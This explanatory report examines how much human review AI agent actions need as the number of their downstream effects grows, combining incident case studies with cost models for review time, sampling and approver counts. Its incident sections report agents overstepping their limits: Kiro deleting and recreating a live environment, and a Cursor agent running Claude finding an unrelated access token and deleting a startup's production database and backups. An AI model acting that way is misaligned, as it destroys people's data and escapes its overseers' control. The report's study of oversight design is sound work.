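# Scaling the review of AI actions to the number of effects one approval triggers

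## What does it mean for one approval to have many effects?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, and many agents ask for a person's approval before they change anything. For example, an agent tidying a company's customer database finds a misspelled street name in one record and asks to correct it. A clerk compares the two spellings and clicks "approve". Later, the agent finds what looks like the same misspelling elsewhere and asks to run the same correction on a million records. The prompt looks the same and takes just as little time to approve, but a wrong correction could now spoil up to a million addresses instead of one. Companies that deploy agents have to decide whether the larger request deserves more checking and, if so, how much and what kind.

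The *fan-out* of an approved action is the number of separate downstream effects it triggers, which was one for the single record and a million for the later request. Multiplying the fan-out by the stakes of each effect gives the *decision leverage*, the total consequence of one approval. Engineers have no settled term for this quantity. If a wrong address costs the company $3 in returned post, the clerk's two approvals have a leverage of $3 and $3 million. If the stakes vary between effects, the leverage is their sum. *Review intensity* is the effort that goes into checking an action before it takes full effect, including reviewers, hours, tests and evidence. Both of the clerk's approvals had the same review intensity, a glance, although their leverage differed by a factor of a million.

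A single approval for a command that corrects a million records risks a *shared error*, one mistake repeated in every record the command changes. A clerk who approved the corrections one at a time would also make some mistakes, but they would be scattered across the database and mostly unrelated.

Engineers call the set of systems, records or people that a faulty action can harm its *blast radius*. This overlaps with fan-out, which counts only the effects of an action that works as requested. If the script that corrects the addresses can also write to the billing table, then billing is within its blast radius, even though nobody asked for a change there.

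Writers measure blast radius in incompatible ways. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) count the records, accounts, systems or dollars within an action's scope. They multiply that count by the probability and severity of a harmful action to get expected harm; without the probability, the product is close to decision leverage. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for corporate security officers, treats blast radius itself as scope times severity. Kang (2025), in a talk on cloud architecture, uses the term to mean the maximum impact of a failure. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) uses an average instead of a maximum. For every service within a few links of the one an agent would repair, it multiplies the service's share of traffic by the chance that the repair will degrade that service, then adds up the results. Two teams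 can't usefully compare their blast-radius figures until both have explained what they counted.

### How an agent comes to ask

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an agent's work as a loop. The model plans a step, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs a person. The paper's example is submitting business expenses. The agent transcribes each receipt, pulls out the amount and the vendor, and submits the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may pause and ask whether to fetch the expense policy before trying again.

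That pause comes from the model's own judgement. Other pauses come from the *harness*, the layer of instructions and guardrails around the model, which can force a stop before every expense submission whatever the model thinks of it. Users add settings of their own, and can mark each kind of action "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe an arrangement in which software blocks forbidden actions outright, lets listed low-risk ones through, and sends only the remainder to a person. Their reason for keeping the remainder small is *approval fatigue*, the tendency of people who face many requests to accept them without checking. (They also use "fan-out" in another sense, for a coordinating agent that splits a task among parallel workers.)

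### Four forms of one-to-many approval

The million-record correction is a *batch operation*, one command that applies the same action to many items. For example, an email assistant might ask to delete every promotional message older than a year. Batches are the easiest form to review in one respect, because the items already exist. The assistant can report that 14,000 messages match, and the owner can open twenty of them before approving the deletion.

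A *standing permission* comes with no such list. When someone clicks "always allow" to let an assistant read their calendar, the approval also covers future actions of the same kind, and its fan-out depends on how often the assistant uses it. The same click might cover three actions for one user and thirty thousand for another. Agents can also grant standing permissions. If an agent shares a folder with a contractor, every later visit by the contractor follows from that one act. For this reason, *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), a scale for grading the harm that agents do, scores grants of access separately from other effects. Plan Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, falls between a batch and a standing permission. The user approves a whole plan, which may have dozens of steps, before any of them happens. The user can read the steps first and can still intervene once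 the work has begun.

Changing a rule or a configuration has effects through later decisions by other people or systems. Unlike a standing permission, which widens what the agent may do, a rule change alters what happens to everyone the rule covers. Suppose a shop automatically pays refunds below $20, and an agent asks to raise that limit to $200. Once the agent edits that one number, the shop pays every claim between $20 and $200 without human review, even after the agent has finished its task and shut down.

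A *fleet-wide change* reaches every running copy of a system, as when a manufacturer updates the software on all its phones. The copies might also be servers, vehicles or instances of an AI model. Because they are alike, a fault that stops one is likely to stop the others, often within the same hour. Nagaraj and Lee simulated this for fleets of agents built on one underlying model, using illustrative numbers. The agents' failures were correlated, so adding more agents did essentially nothing to spread the risk.

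Many approvals combine these forms. A retailer that pushes the new refund limit to the tills in all its branches has made both a rule change and a fleet-wide change with one click.

### Fan-out, severity, reversibility and dependency

Counting effects leaves out how bad each one is. Suppose an agent asks to send a newsletter to a million readers. The fan-out is a million and nobody can recall the message, but the worst likely outcome is a dead link that wastes five seconds of each reader's time, or about 1,400 hours in total. Another agent asks to delete one database that holds the only copy of thirty years of a research station's measurements. The fan-out is one, but the deletion would permanently destroy all of that data. A reviewer who went by fan-out alone would examine the newsletter closely and approve the deletion with little scrutiny.

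Fan-out depends on the unit of counting, which is a choice. Deleting the database could count as one effect or, since it holds ten million rows, as ten million. Decision leverage is less sensitive to this choice, because ten million small losses should add up to the same total as one very large loss of the whole archive. A review rule that uses only the raw count lacks this protection, so whoever writes it has to fix the unit in advance.

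Google's engineers make the same distinction between severity and number in their advice on automatic responses to overload. They warn against letting automation make unsupervised policy changes that are either large in magnitude, such as one server refusing every request, or substantial in scope, such as all servers refusing some requests. They suggest giving the automation a budget of changes that only a human can refill once it runs out.

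*Reversibility* is how fully and how quickly people can undo an effect. It is easy to mistake for the existence of a backup. Nagaraj and Lee treat it as a discount on severity:

severity = magnitude × (1 − ψ), where ψ = P(detected in time) × P(repaired, given detection)

Suppose the company with the misspelled streets notices half of its bad corrections before any post goes out, and can restore four out of five of those. Then ψ is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and 60% of the damage remains. Perfect backups would raise ψ only to 0.5, because nobody restores a record they believe is right. Nagaraj and Lee also point out that the formula is weaker under attack. An attacker who takes over an agent will try to widen its access and suppress its logs, so reach grows as the chance of repair falls. In their worked example, the true expected harm was 2.1 times the figure they got by estimating each factor separately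 and multiplying.

*Dependency* is how many other systems or people rely on the thing that the action changes. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has described a failure in DynamoDB, one of its database services, in which two automated processes interfered with each other and left a single record empty. That record was in the directory that translates the service's regional name into network addresses, so every program that looked up the service by that name depended on it.

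Dependency is easy to confuse with fan-out. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents respond to risk, separates "scale" from dependency, reversibility and three other risk mechanisms, and defines scale by what the action directly touches. By that definition, the new refund limit has a scale of one, because the agent edits one number, and everything else about it is dependency. Its fan-out is still large, because each refund that the new limit lets through is an effect of the approval, even if the limit is a good one. A correct update to the directory entry, by contrast, changes nothing for the programs that use it, which still reach the database as before. Those programs are affected only if the update fails, so they belong to dependency and the blast radius rather than to fan-out.

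Some schemes combine several of these properties into one number. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on how agents delegate work to one another, scores each resource from 0 to 1 by adding 0.4 times its scope, 0.4 times its irreversibility and 0.2 times the sensitivity of its data. One user's calendar entry scores 0.14 and a shared team document scores 0.40. A single score is convenient for setting limits, but it doesn't show which properties produced it. If the data are not sensitive, a fully reversible change that reaches everybody and a permanent change that reaches almost nobody both score 0.4, though they probably need different kinds of checking.

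### What review can consist of

The simplest review is one person's decision, and its value depends a good deal on what that person sees. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sending the reviewer a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of the agent's actions so far. It sorts actions into three *risk tiers*, each with its own level of review. The agent carries out actions in the lowest tier alone, notifies an operator about those in the middle tier, and waits for explicit approval for those in the highest.

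A second approver adds a check on the first if the two really are separate. GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, the manual for a widely used code-hosting service, describes a reviewer setting that doesn't guarantee this separation. A team can name up to six required reviewers for a software release, but only one has to approve it, so a longer list doesn't mean more scrutiny. To guarantee that a second person reviews the release, the team has to turn on a separate option that stops whoever started it from approving it. Administrators can bypass all these rules unless the team switches the bypass off.

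Automated tests are easy to repeat, and a program can check all million corrected addresses against a postal directory, while a clerk could check only a few dozen. On GitHub, outside monitoring and quality-control services can block a release until their own checks pass. AWS automatically filters out clear policy violations before human review, so reviewers see mostly the doubtful cases.

Review can also continue while the action is under way. In a *staged release*, the operator applies a change to a small share of its targets and widens it only if no fault appears. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, says the company does this by default for new agent access, switching it on for a small group and watching the activity data before expanding. For the misspelled streets, the operator would first correct a thousand records and wait to see whether any post comes back.

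A waiting period doesn't require a reviewer. GitHub's timer can delay a release by one minute to thirty days, during which someone may notice a problem or withdraw the request. The delay counts as review only to the extent that someone uses the time to examine the release.

### The claim and its rivals

The claim at issue is that, of two otherwise similar actions, the one that triggers more effects should get more review before it takes full effect. One rival view is that every action should get the same review. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes a default of this kind, under which Claude Code must ask before any action that modifies code or systems. Another view is that review should depend on reversibility. Amazon, for example, makes "two-way door" decisions quickly because it can reverse them, and "one-way door" decisions more methodically.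 The third view is that an action's reach should be limited instead of the action being reviewed. Clinton, for example, advises a company that fears losing its production database to remove the delete command from the agent's tools.

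## What has gone wrong when one AI-assisted change reached many systems?

The rival views lead to different diagnoses when a change goes wrong. Someone who wants more review for changes with more effects would look for an approval that was too light. Someone who puts reversibility first would look for a missing backup, and someone who prefers to limit reach would look for access the agent never needed. Several accidents involving AI tools in 2025 and 2026 were covered well enough to try out these diagnoses. Reporters cover failures, so we can't tell from these cases how often reviewers prevent them. Much of the detail comes from leaked documents, company statements and one side's posts on social media.

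### The Amazon retail outages of March 2026

The Financial Times counted four high-severity incidents on Amazon's retail site in one week in early March 2026. On 2 March, shoppers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. Amazon's marketplaces worldwide had about 1.6 million errors and lost 120,000 orders that day, according to NDTV's summary of a Business Insider report on internal documents. Amazon Q, the company's AI coding assistant, was one of the triggers.

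On 5 March, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for nearly six hours, and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders, more than fifty times as many as on 2 March. According to the documents, someone had deployed a change without using the company's formal process for documenting and approving it. The blog openclawai-io.pages.dev, which also draws on Business Insider, reports that orders in North America fell by 99%.

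The Financial Times based its report on a briefing note and emails for an Amazon staff meeting on 10 March. In the note, Amazon's managers described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *‘Proceed with caution’*. The newspaper, whose reporters had seen both versions of the note, said someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, treats the deletion as a sign that Amazon hid AI's role, but it is hard to be sure, since an editor might remove a cause because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong.

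Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's e-commerce infrastructure, responded with a 90-day "code safety reset". It applied to about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect shoppers and include ordering and payments. Engineers who changed one of these systems would need to have two people review the work, record the change in an internal documentation and approval tool, and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell called the measures "controlled friction" and described them as temporary. Amazon would also invest in more durable safeguards, some with fixed rules and some using AI agents.

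The reset is a real but coarse example of scaling review with a change's reach. Amazon required the same heavier review for every change to its most important systems, without trying to count each change's effects. According to Business Insider, rewording a button on the payment page would therefore need as many reviewers as rewriting how the site calculates a price. The reset is good evidence of what Amazon's managers thought was missing, but the company does not appear to have published the results, so it isn't yet evidence that a second reviewer prevents outages.

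Amazon disputes much of this. In a rebuttal published on 11 March, the company said that the outages were unrelated and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated page on an internal wiki. Amazon attributes the incident to user error and says its systems allowed the error to have "broader impact than it should have". It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS. Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, although the Financial Times had reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to sign off their AI-assisted changes. The company adds that the newspaper has corrected some of its initial assertions, and that the meeting was a regular weekly one.

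Amazon could run the reset and still truthfully deny new approval rules aimed at AI users, because the reset covered engineers who worked on certain systems, whether or not they used AI. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the reset and the denial, along with a statement from an Amazon spokesperson that doesn't dispute the reset. Accounts of the senior sign-off requirement directly conflict, and the public record doesn't settle which is correct.

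Both sides accept that one incident, presumably the one on 2 March, involved an AI tool and that a mistake spread further than it should have. Some retellings of the Financial Times story, such as heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon*, also link the larger, six-hour outage to AI-generated changes. According to Business Insider's documents, the cause was the skipped approval process, and Amazon rules out AI-written code. About 98% of the orders lost on the two days were lost in this larger outage, which neither the documents nor Amazon attributes to AI.

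They still disagree about whether the incidents form a pattern. Treadwell dated the trend to the third quarter of 2025 and, according to CNBC, wrote that Amazon had not fully established best practices and safeguards for generative AI. Amazon has a commercial interest in there being no pattern, because it sells AI coding tools to its cloud customers. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, can't recall AWS ever demanding a correction to a newspaper's coverage of an ordinary outage. That is a reason to read the rebuttal carefully, but it doesn't show that any statement in it is untrue.

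Heavier review might not have prevented the outage on 5 March, because the change bypassed the approval process Amazon already had. A rule requiring a second reviewer could have failed in the same way unless the deployment software refused any change that lacked the approvals. The first thing missing was enforcement, and without it the number of required reviewers matters very little. A reviewer that morning could not have known that 6.3 million orders were at stake, but could probably have known that shoppers depended on the system, which is all that Amazon's Tier-1 list requires.

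If the orders were lost at an even rate over the six hours, about 17,500 a minute, undoing the change after ten minutes would also have saved about 97% of them. A staged release might have exposed the fault while it affected only a few shoppers. Engineers proposed the same remedy after outages at CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and Google Cloud.

A second reviewer who knew the system at first hand would have had a better chance of catching the bad advice from the wiki. A reviewer or second AI tool that relied on the same outdated page would have approved it, so adding more reviewers who consulted that page would have helped little. Amazon's explanation points towards limiting how far a change can reach, since Amazon describes the engineer's mistake as ordinary and the spread of the damage as the fault in its systems. The company says that it has addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance.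 That removes one piece of bad advice, but the next could spread just as far unless Amazon has also changed what a single mistake can affect.

Having two reviewers per change also takes a good deal of engineers' time. AI tools let Amazon's engineers ship more code, which gives reviewers more to read. The company also cut roughly 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Some of its developers told the Financial Times that critical incidents had become more frequent since the cuts, but Amazon denies any connection.

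### The Kiro incident

Amazon and the Financial Times had already clashed over a smaller failure at AWS in mid-December 2025, which involved Kiro, an Amazon coding tool that can act on its own. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro change a live system, and that the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. GeekWire, which compared the two companies' accounts, also relays a senior AWS employee's view that such outages were "small but entirely foreseeable" because the engineers had let the agent work without human intervention.

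Amazon attributes the interruption to a misconfigured role, meaning that the set of permissions under which a person or program acts was too broad. The company argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person entering commands manually. Amazon says the interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about it. Quinn objects to counting this as one region out of 39, because the region was in mainland China, which AWS runs as a separate partition, and Cost Explorer failed for that whole partition. The Financial Times also reported a second AI-related incident at AWS. Amazon called that claim "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened in another part of Amazon.

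A review rule based on fan-out would probably have let Kiro's plan through, because the plan touched only one environment behind one reporting tool and, according to Amazon, hardly anyone noticed the result. A rule based on the type of action would have been more likely to stop it, because a person asked to approve the deletion of a live environment has an obvious reason to ask why. Narrower permissions would have worked without relying on anyone's attention. If the role had not allowed Kiro to delete the environment, Kiro would have had to find another fix or ask for help.

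Amazon's remedy was "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the systems that customers use. Quinn takes this to mean that a colleague must review each AI-generated production change, and remarks that Amazon has been laying off the people who would have to do it. Amazon's wording better fits a different reading, in which a colleague reviews who or what gets access. On that reading, Amazon has moved review to the approval that allows the most later actions, since access is a standing permission. Reviewing it once takes much less time than reviewing each action, but the reviewer has to judge the access before anyone knows what the agent will do with it.

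### Coding agents that deleted databases

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The account comes from a public post by the company's founder, Jer Crane. According to the blog Botcrawl's retelling, the agent had a problem with the login details for a test environment. It searched files unrelated to its task and found an access token for Railway, the company's cloud provider. It then used the token to delete the wrong storage volume.

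That single request destroyed the production database. Railway also let it wipe the volume's backups, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that customers faced more than 30 hours of disruption, which effectively stopped business for some, though the company eventually recovered the data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* traces the failure to the agent's production-level access to Railway's infrastructure. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* adds that Railway's interface carried out destructive requests without requiring confirmation.

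Nobody approved this deletion, so the case is much more relevant to whether a destructive command should need any approval than to how review should grow with the number of effects. A person asked to approve "delete the production volume" would very likely have refused without needing a count of records. A rule that sent every permanent deletion to a person would have caught the request, while a rule based on the number of storage volumes would have counted only one. The confirmation would have to come from a person, though, because an agent that can send the delete request can often send the confirmation too.

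PocketOS could also have avoided the loss without a reviewer. If the agent's token had been unable to delete production data, the request would have failed, whatever the agent intended. A backup that the token could not delete would not have prevented the deletion, but it would have shortened the recovery. In Nagaraj and Lee's formula, reversibility requires both timely detection and repair. The deletion at PocketOS was easy to detect because the customers' software stopped working, but the same request also deleted the backups, which were the most obvious means of repair.

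In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) describes a July 2026 case in which Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed the database. The developer had given the agent unrestricted rights, and the backups saved only part of the data.

If the agent had needed approval and had written the request itself, it would presumably have described a routine operation on test data that affected no customers. A rule that scaled review to the agent's estimate of the operation's reach would then have put the request in the lowest risk tier. A reviewer could have caught the mistake only by seeing the database's name and the number of live records from a source other than the agent. Withholding the right to destroy production data would have stopped the agent even though it was confused about which environment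 it was in. A complete and recent backup would have limited the loss in either case.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a television show's production server wiped a finished season, destroying months of work. The fan-out again depends on whether we count one season or many video files, but either way the agent had too much access if its task did not require deleting finished work.

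Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The number of files alone would have been a useful warning. At about 466 deletions a second, a person watching the screen could have saved only a fraction of the files. Checking every file beforehand at one second each would have taken more than 13 hours, so a reviewer would have had to check the command and a sample of the files. A cap on deletions would have been simpler. If the agent deleted files one at a time at a steady rate, a limit of 100 without fresh approval would have stopped it after about a fifth of a second, as long as it could not raise the limit itself.

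## How much extra review does a larger fan-out justify?

Most of these accidents happened without any review of the harmful step, so they don't show how long a reviewer should have spent on it. Simple arithmetic gives a first answer. Take again the agent that is about to correct a misspelled street name in many records, and suppose the company sends parcels and loses $20 on each wrong address. A reviewer could spend ten minutes on the script or two days. More time costs more in wages but reduces the chance that a mistake gets through. The best review time minimizes the sum of wages and expected losses.

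### The optimal number of hours

Call the fan-out N, the chance that the script is wrong p, the loss per wrong record h, and the cost of an hour of review c. Suppose also that each hour of review catches the same fraction of whatever flaws the earlier hours missed. The chance that a flaw escapes r hours of review is then e^(−kr), where k measures how effective an hour is. The company's expected cost is

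cost = c·r + N·p·h·e^(−kr)

The first term is the reviewer's pay and the second is the expected loss, which falls by less with each hour than with the one before. The reviewer should stop when another minute would cost as much as it saves. At that point c = kNph·e^(−kr), which gives

r* = (1/k) · ln(kNph / c)

If kNph is smaller than c, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and the best amount of review is none.

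For example, suppose the script has a 1% chance of being wrong, an hour of review costs $100, and each hour halves the chance of missing a flaw, so k = ln 2, or about 0.69.

| Records changed | Expected loss without review | Best review time | Expected loss after review | Chance that a wrong script runs | Loss if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $100 | none | $100 | 1% | $10,000 |
| 1,000 | $200 | 0.5 hours | $144 | 0.72% | $20,000 |
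| 10,000 | $2,000 | 3.8 hours | $144 | 0.072% | $200,000 |
| 100,000 | $20,000 | 7.1 hours | $144 | 0.0072% | $2 million |
| 1,000,000 | $200,000 | 10.4 hours | $144 | 0.00072% | $20 million |

Below about 720 records, review costs more than it saves. Above that, each doubling of the fan-out justifies one more hour of review. A correction to a million records therefore justifies less than three times as much review as a correction to 10,000, although it affects a hundred times as many. If the company scaled review in proportion to the number of records, it would spend about 380 hours, or $38,000, on the million-record script, and the extra time would remove at most $144 of expected loss (c/k, which does not depend on N).

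The $144 stays constant because the loss becomes less likely as it gets larger, but many companies would care about the difference between a likely small loss and an unlikely large one. A company that could survive losing $200,000 but not $20 million should review the largest changes for longer than the table suggests. If it considers a tenfold larger loss a hundred times as bad, N² replaces N in the formula. Review time then still grows with the logarithm of the fan-out, but each doubling adds two hours instead of one.

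Software engineers have used the same formula for decades to decide when to stop testing a program and release it. Goel and Okumoto derived it in 1980. *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, by Nagaraju and Fiondella, gives the best release time as (1/b)·ln(ab(c₂ − c₁)/c₃), where a is the expected number of faults, b is the rate at which testers find them, c₂ − c₁ is the extra cost of fixing a fault after release, and c₃ is the cost of testing per unit of time. The expected number of faults times the extra cost of each, a(c₂ − c₁), corresponds to Nph.

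*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a simpler model, in which a company decides what share of an agent's actions to review and a reviewed action does no harm. If errors don't spread from one unreviewed action to the next, the company should review every action when the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and none otherwise. If errors do spread, some review is worthwhile even for actions with low expected harm. In the paper's example, where expected harm is about a third of the review cost, the best policy is to review roughly a fifth of actions. A company can use a model of this kind to decide whether the million-record correction needs a reviewer, but not how long the review should take.

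### What happens if the assumptions are wrong

The logarithm depends on every hour of review being equally effective, but reviewers may well find the obvious mistakes first. Suppose the first hour halves the chance that a mistake escapes, the next halving takes two hours, and the one after that takes four. The best review time then grows with the square root of the fan-out, to about 3.5 hours for 10,000 records and 44 hours for a million. The estimate of ten hours for a million records is therefore sensitive to the assumption that every hour is equally effective. It is safer to conclude only that the best review time eventually grows more slowly than the fan-out, as long as reviewers catch less in later hours than in earlier ones.

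Nobody will know p, h or N exactly either. Under the original assumptions, getting any of them wrong by a factor of two changes the best review time by only one hour. But guessing too low costs more than guessing too high. If the company thinks a million-record change touches only 100,000 records, it stops reviewing after 7.1 hours and its expected total cost rises by $966. If it thinks the change touches ten million, it reviews for 13.8 hours and its expected total cost rises by only $202.

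Nagaraju and Fiondella found a similar problem in real test data. They used a record of 397 software faults, set the cost of a fault at $100 before release and $15,000 after it, and refitted the formula at regular intervals as the faults came in. A manager who released the software the first time the formula allowed it would have paid 21% more than the true minimum cost. Waiting another twenty intervals would have cut the excess to about 5%. A company with little experience of an agent should probably treat the formula's answer as a lower limit too.

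A more serious problem is that reviewers will miss some flaws however long they look. A flaw caused by the outdated wiki page at Amazon is an example, if the reviewer relies on the same page. Suppose that 10% of wrong scripts contain a flaw that no reviewer could detect. The best review time for a million records hardly changes, falling to 10.3 hours, but the expected loss after review rises from $144 to about $20,100, because review can't reduce a tenth of the original $200,000 expected loss. Another hundred hours of review would cost $10,000 and save less than $144.

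With p and h fixed, the company can reduce the $20,000 only by exposing fewer records to the script. Running it on 10,000 records would put only $200 at risk from undetectable flaws, which helps if someone checks the results before the script runs on the other 990,000. Better backups would lower h, and a more reliable agent would lower p. In this example, undetectable flaws cost more than review and detectable flaws together once the fan-out passes roughly 35,000. This is a strong argument for limiting reach rather than reviewing it, and it gets stronger as the fan-out grows.

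### Shared and independent errors

An hour spent on the script is valuable because the same script changes every record. Suppose instead that the agent reads each of 10,000 records separately, decides how to correct it, and gets 1% of them wrong at random. On average 100 records end up wrong, just as they do with a script that has a 1% chance of being wrong everywhere. The two cases are otherwise very different. The separate decisions almost always produce between 70 and 130 wrong records, while the script produces none 99 times out of 100 and 10,000 the other time. The standard deviations are

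independent errors: √(Np(1 − p)) ≈ 10

shared error: N·√(p(1 − p)) ≈ 995

Even a slight tendency for records to fail together matters. If the correlation between any two records' errors is 0.01, the standard deviation is already about 100.

The formula for review hours applies only to the script. When the agent decides each record separately, checking one decision protects only one record. The expected loss on that record is 20 cents, which pays for about seven seconds of a reviewer's time. Checking decisions individually therefore costs more than it saves, whether there are a hundred records or a million. The company should treat such a batch as many small approvals, even if the agent asks for only one.

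A plan with many different steps falls between the two. Nagaraj and Lee write the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps as 1 − (1 − q)^T, where q is the chance per step. At 0.1% per step, that is about 1% for a ten-step plan and 3.9% for a forty-step plan. The reviewer of the longer plan also has to divide each hour among forty steps, so k falls. If it takes an hour to halve the chance of missing a flaw in one step, it takes about forty hours to do the same for all forty. Review time should therefore grow nearly in proportion to the number of different steps, but much more slowly with the number of records each step touches.

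Insurers care about the same distinction because they can pay for scattered losses out of everybody's premiums. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's agent, but not a thousand simultaneous losses from an upstream failure. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites the market's concentration among a few model providers as a reason to expect losses to occur together. A report Kalinich co-wrote, covered in Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, presents a scenario, not a forecast, in which a severe event causes around $100 billion in direct losses.

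### How large a sample the reviewer needs

When errors are independent, the reviewer can estimate how common they are by checking a random sample. If 1% of a very large batch is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen records are all correct is 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. So a reviewer who opens 299 records has a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. At the same error rate, the sample needed for that chance grows only slightly with batch size, from 258 records for a batch of 1,000 to 294 for 10,000 and 299 for a million.

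This is an argument against scaling review with fan-out only if the company tolerates a fixed *rate* of errors. A clean sample of 299 is consistent with nearly 1% of the records being wrong, which is nearly 10,000 records in a batch of a million. If the company can tolerate only about a hundred wrong parcels regardless of batch size, the reviewer of that batch has to rule out an error rate of 0.01%, which takes a sample of about 29,500. For a fixed number of tolerable errors, the sample grows in proportion to the batch.

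Factory inspectors have long had to decide how much more to check when a shipment is larger. NIST, the US standards institute, describes a military standard for accepting or rejecting shipments, MIL-STD-105E, under which the inspector first decides on an acceptable quality level. The inspector then picks one of seven "inspection levels", which set how the sample size depends on the size of the shipment. Inspectors presumably get this choice because a missed defect matters more in some products than in others.

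Samples are even more useful against an error that appears in every item, since checking one record is enough to reveal it. They are much less useful when the error affects only a small part of the data. Suppose the script fails only for addresses in one small town, which make up 0.1% of the records. A random sample of 299 would include one of those addresses only 26% of the time. In a batch of a million, the reviewer would therefore have a 74% chance of missing a mistake that affects a thousand customers. Deliberately checking some unusual addresses would help more than doubling the random sample.

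### How many people should have to approve

Companies often respond to larger stakes by adding approvers, as Amazon did with its second reviewer, rather than by giving one reviewer more time. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, examines how an organisation's structure combines the mistakes of its members, who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. Sah and Stiglitz worked out the best number of approvers two years later.

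The model in Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, has two kinds of project. Each approver passes a good project with probability g and a bad one with the smaller probability b. In what they call a hierarchy, each approver sees only the projects that the previous one passed, and a project goes ahead only if all n approve it. Good projects then survive with probability gⁿ and bad ones with probability bⁿ. The best number of levels is

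n* = ln(β · ln b / ln g) / ln(g/b)

where β is the potential loss from bad projects divided by the potential gain from good ones, after an adjustment for the cost of evaluating them. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that the organisation should have fewer levels if evaluation is more expensive or if more of the projects are good. As agents become more reliable, then, their requests should need fewer approvers.

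This formula also contains a logarithm, but fan-out affects it differently. A larger batch multiplies both the gains from a good script and the losses from a bad one, so β hardly changes once the approvers' pay is small by comparison. Suppose that each correct change to an address is worth $1 to the company, and that an approver passes 95% of good scripts and 20% of bad ones. For a million records, the expected benefit is $790,000 with no approver, $900,500 with one and about $885,500 with two. The second approver prevents $32,000 of expected losses but forgoes $47,000 of expected gains by rejecting good scripts. Both amounts grow in proportion to the number of records, so a second approver is never worthwhile. At $100 per evaluation, the first becomes worthwhile at about 900 records.

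Severity affects the best number of approvers differently from fan-out. If a wrong address cost $200 instead of $20, while a right one was still worth $1, three approvers would be best. Decision leverage does not capture this difference, because it treats ten times as many effects and ten times the loss per effect as equivalent.

The example understates the second approver's value because it treats a refusal as final. In most companies someone can explain or repair a good script and submit it again. If a mistaken refusal costs only a tenth of the script's value, adding the second approver loses about $4,700 and saves $32,000. Even then, the best number of approvers stops growing once the batch is large enough to cover their pay. The earlier formula gave a different answer because it left out refusals of good scripts. A larger fan-out therefore justifies more hours of checking but not, by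 itself, giving more people a veto.

Sah and Stiglitz also analyse the opposite arrangement, a "polyarchy", in which a project goes ahead as soon as any one person accepts it. GitHub allows a list of up to six reviewers, only one of whom has to approve. This comes close to a polyarchy if someone who is refused by one reviewer can try the next. With the same approvers as before, a bad script submitted to all six in turn would get through 74% of the time, compared with 20% for a single approver and 4% for two who must both agree. Under those conditions, adding reviewers to the list weakens the review.

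These figures assume that approvers make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that half of the bad scripts that fool one approver would fool anybody, because everyone relies on the same outdated page. A second approver then cuts the share of bad scripts that get through from 20% to 11%, instead of to 4%, and adding more approvers can't cut it below 10%.

This problem seems to be severe among AI reviewers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine AI judges made the same mistakes on 1,000 test items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. A panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is equivalent to roughly n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a ρ of 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and a panel of any size would be equivalent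 to at most 2.6.

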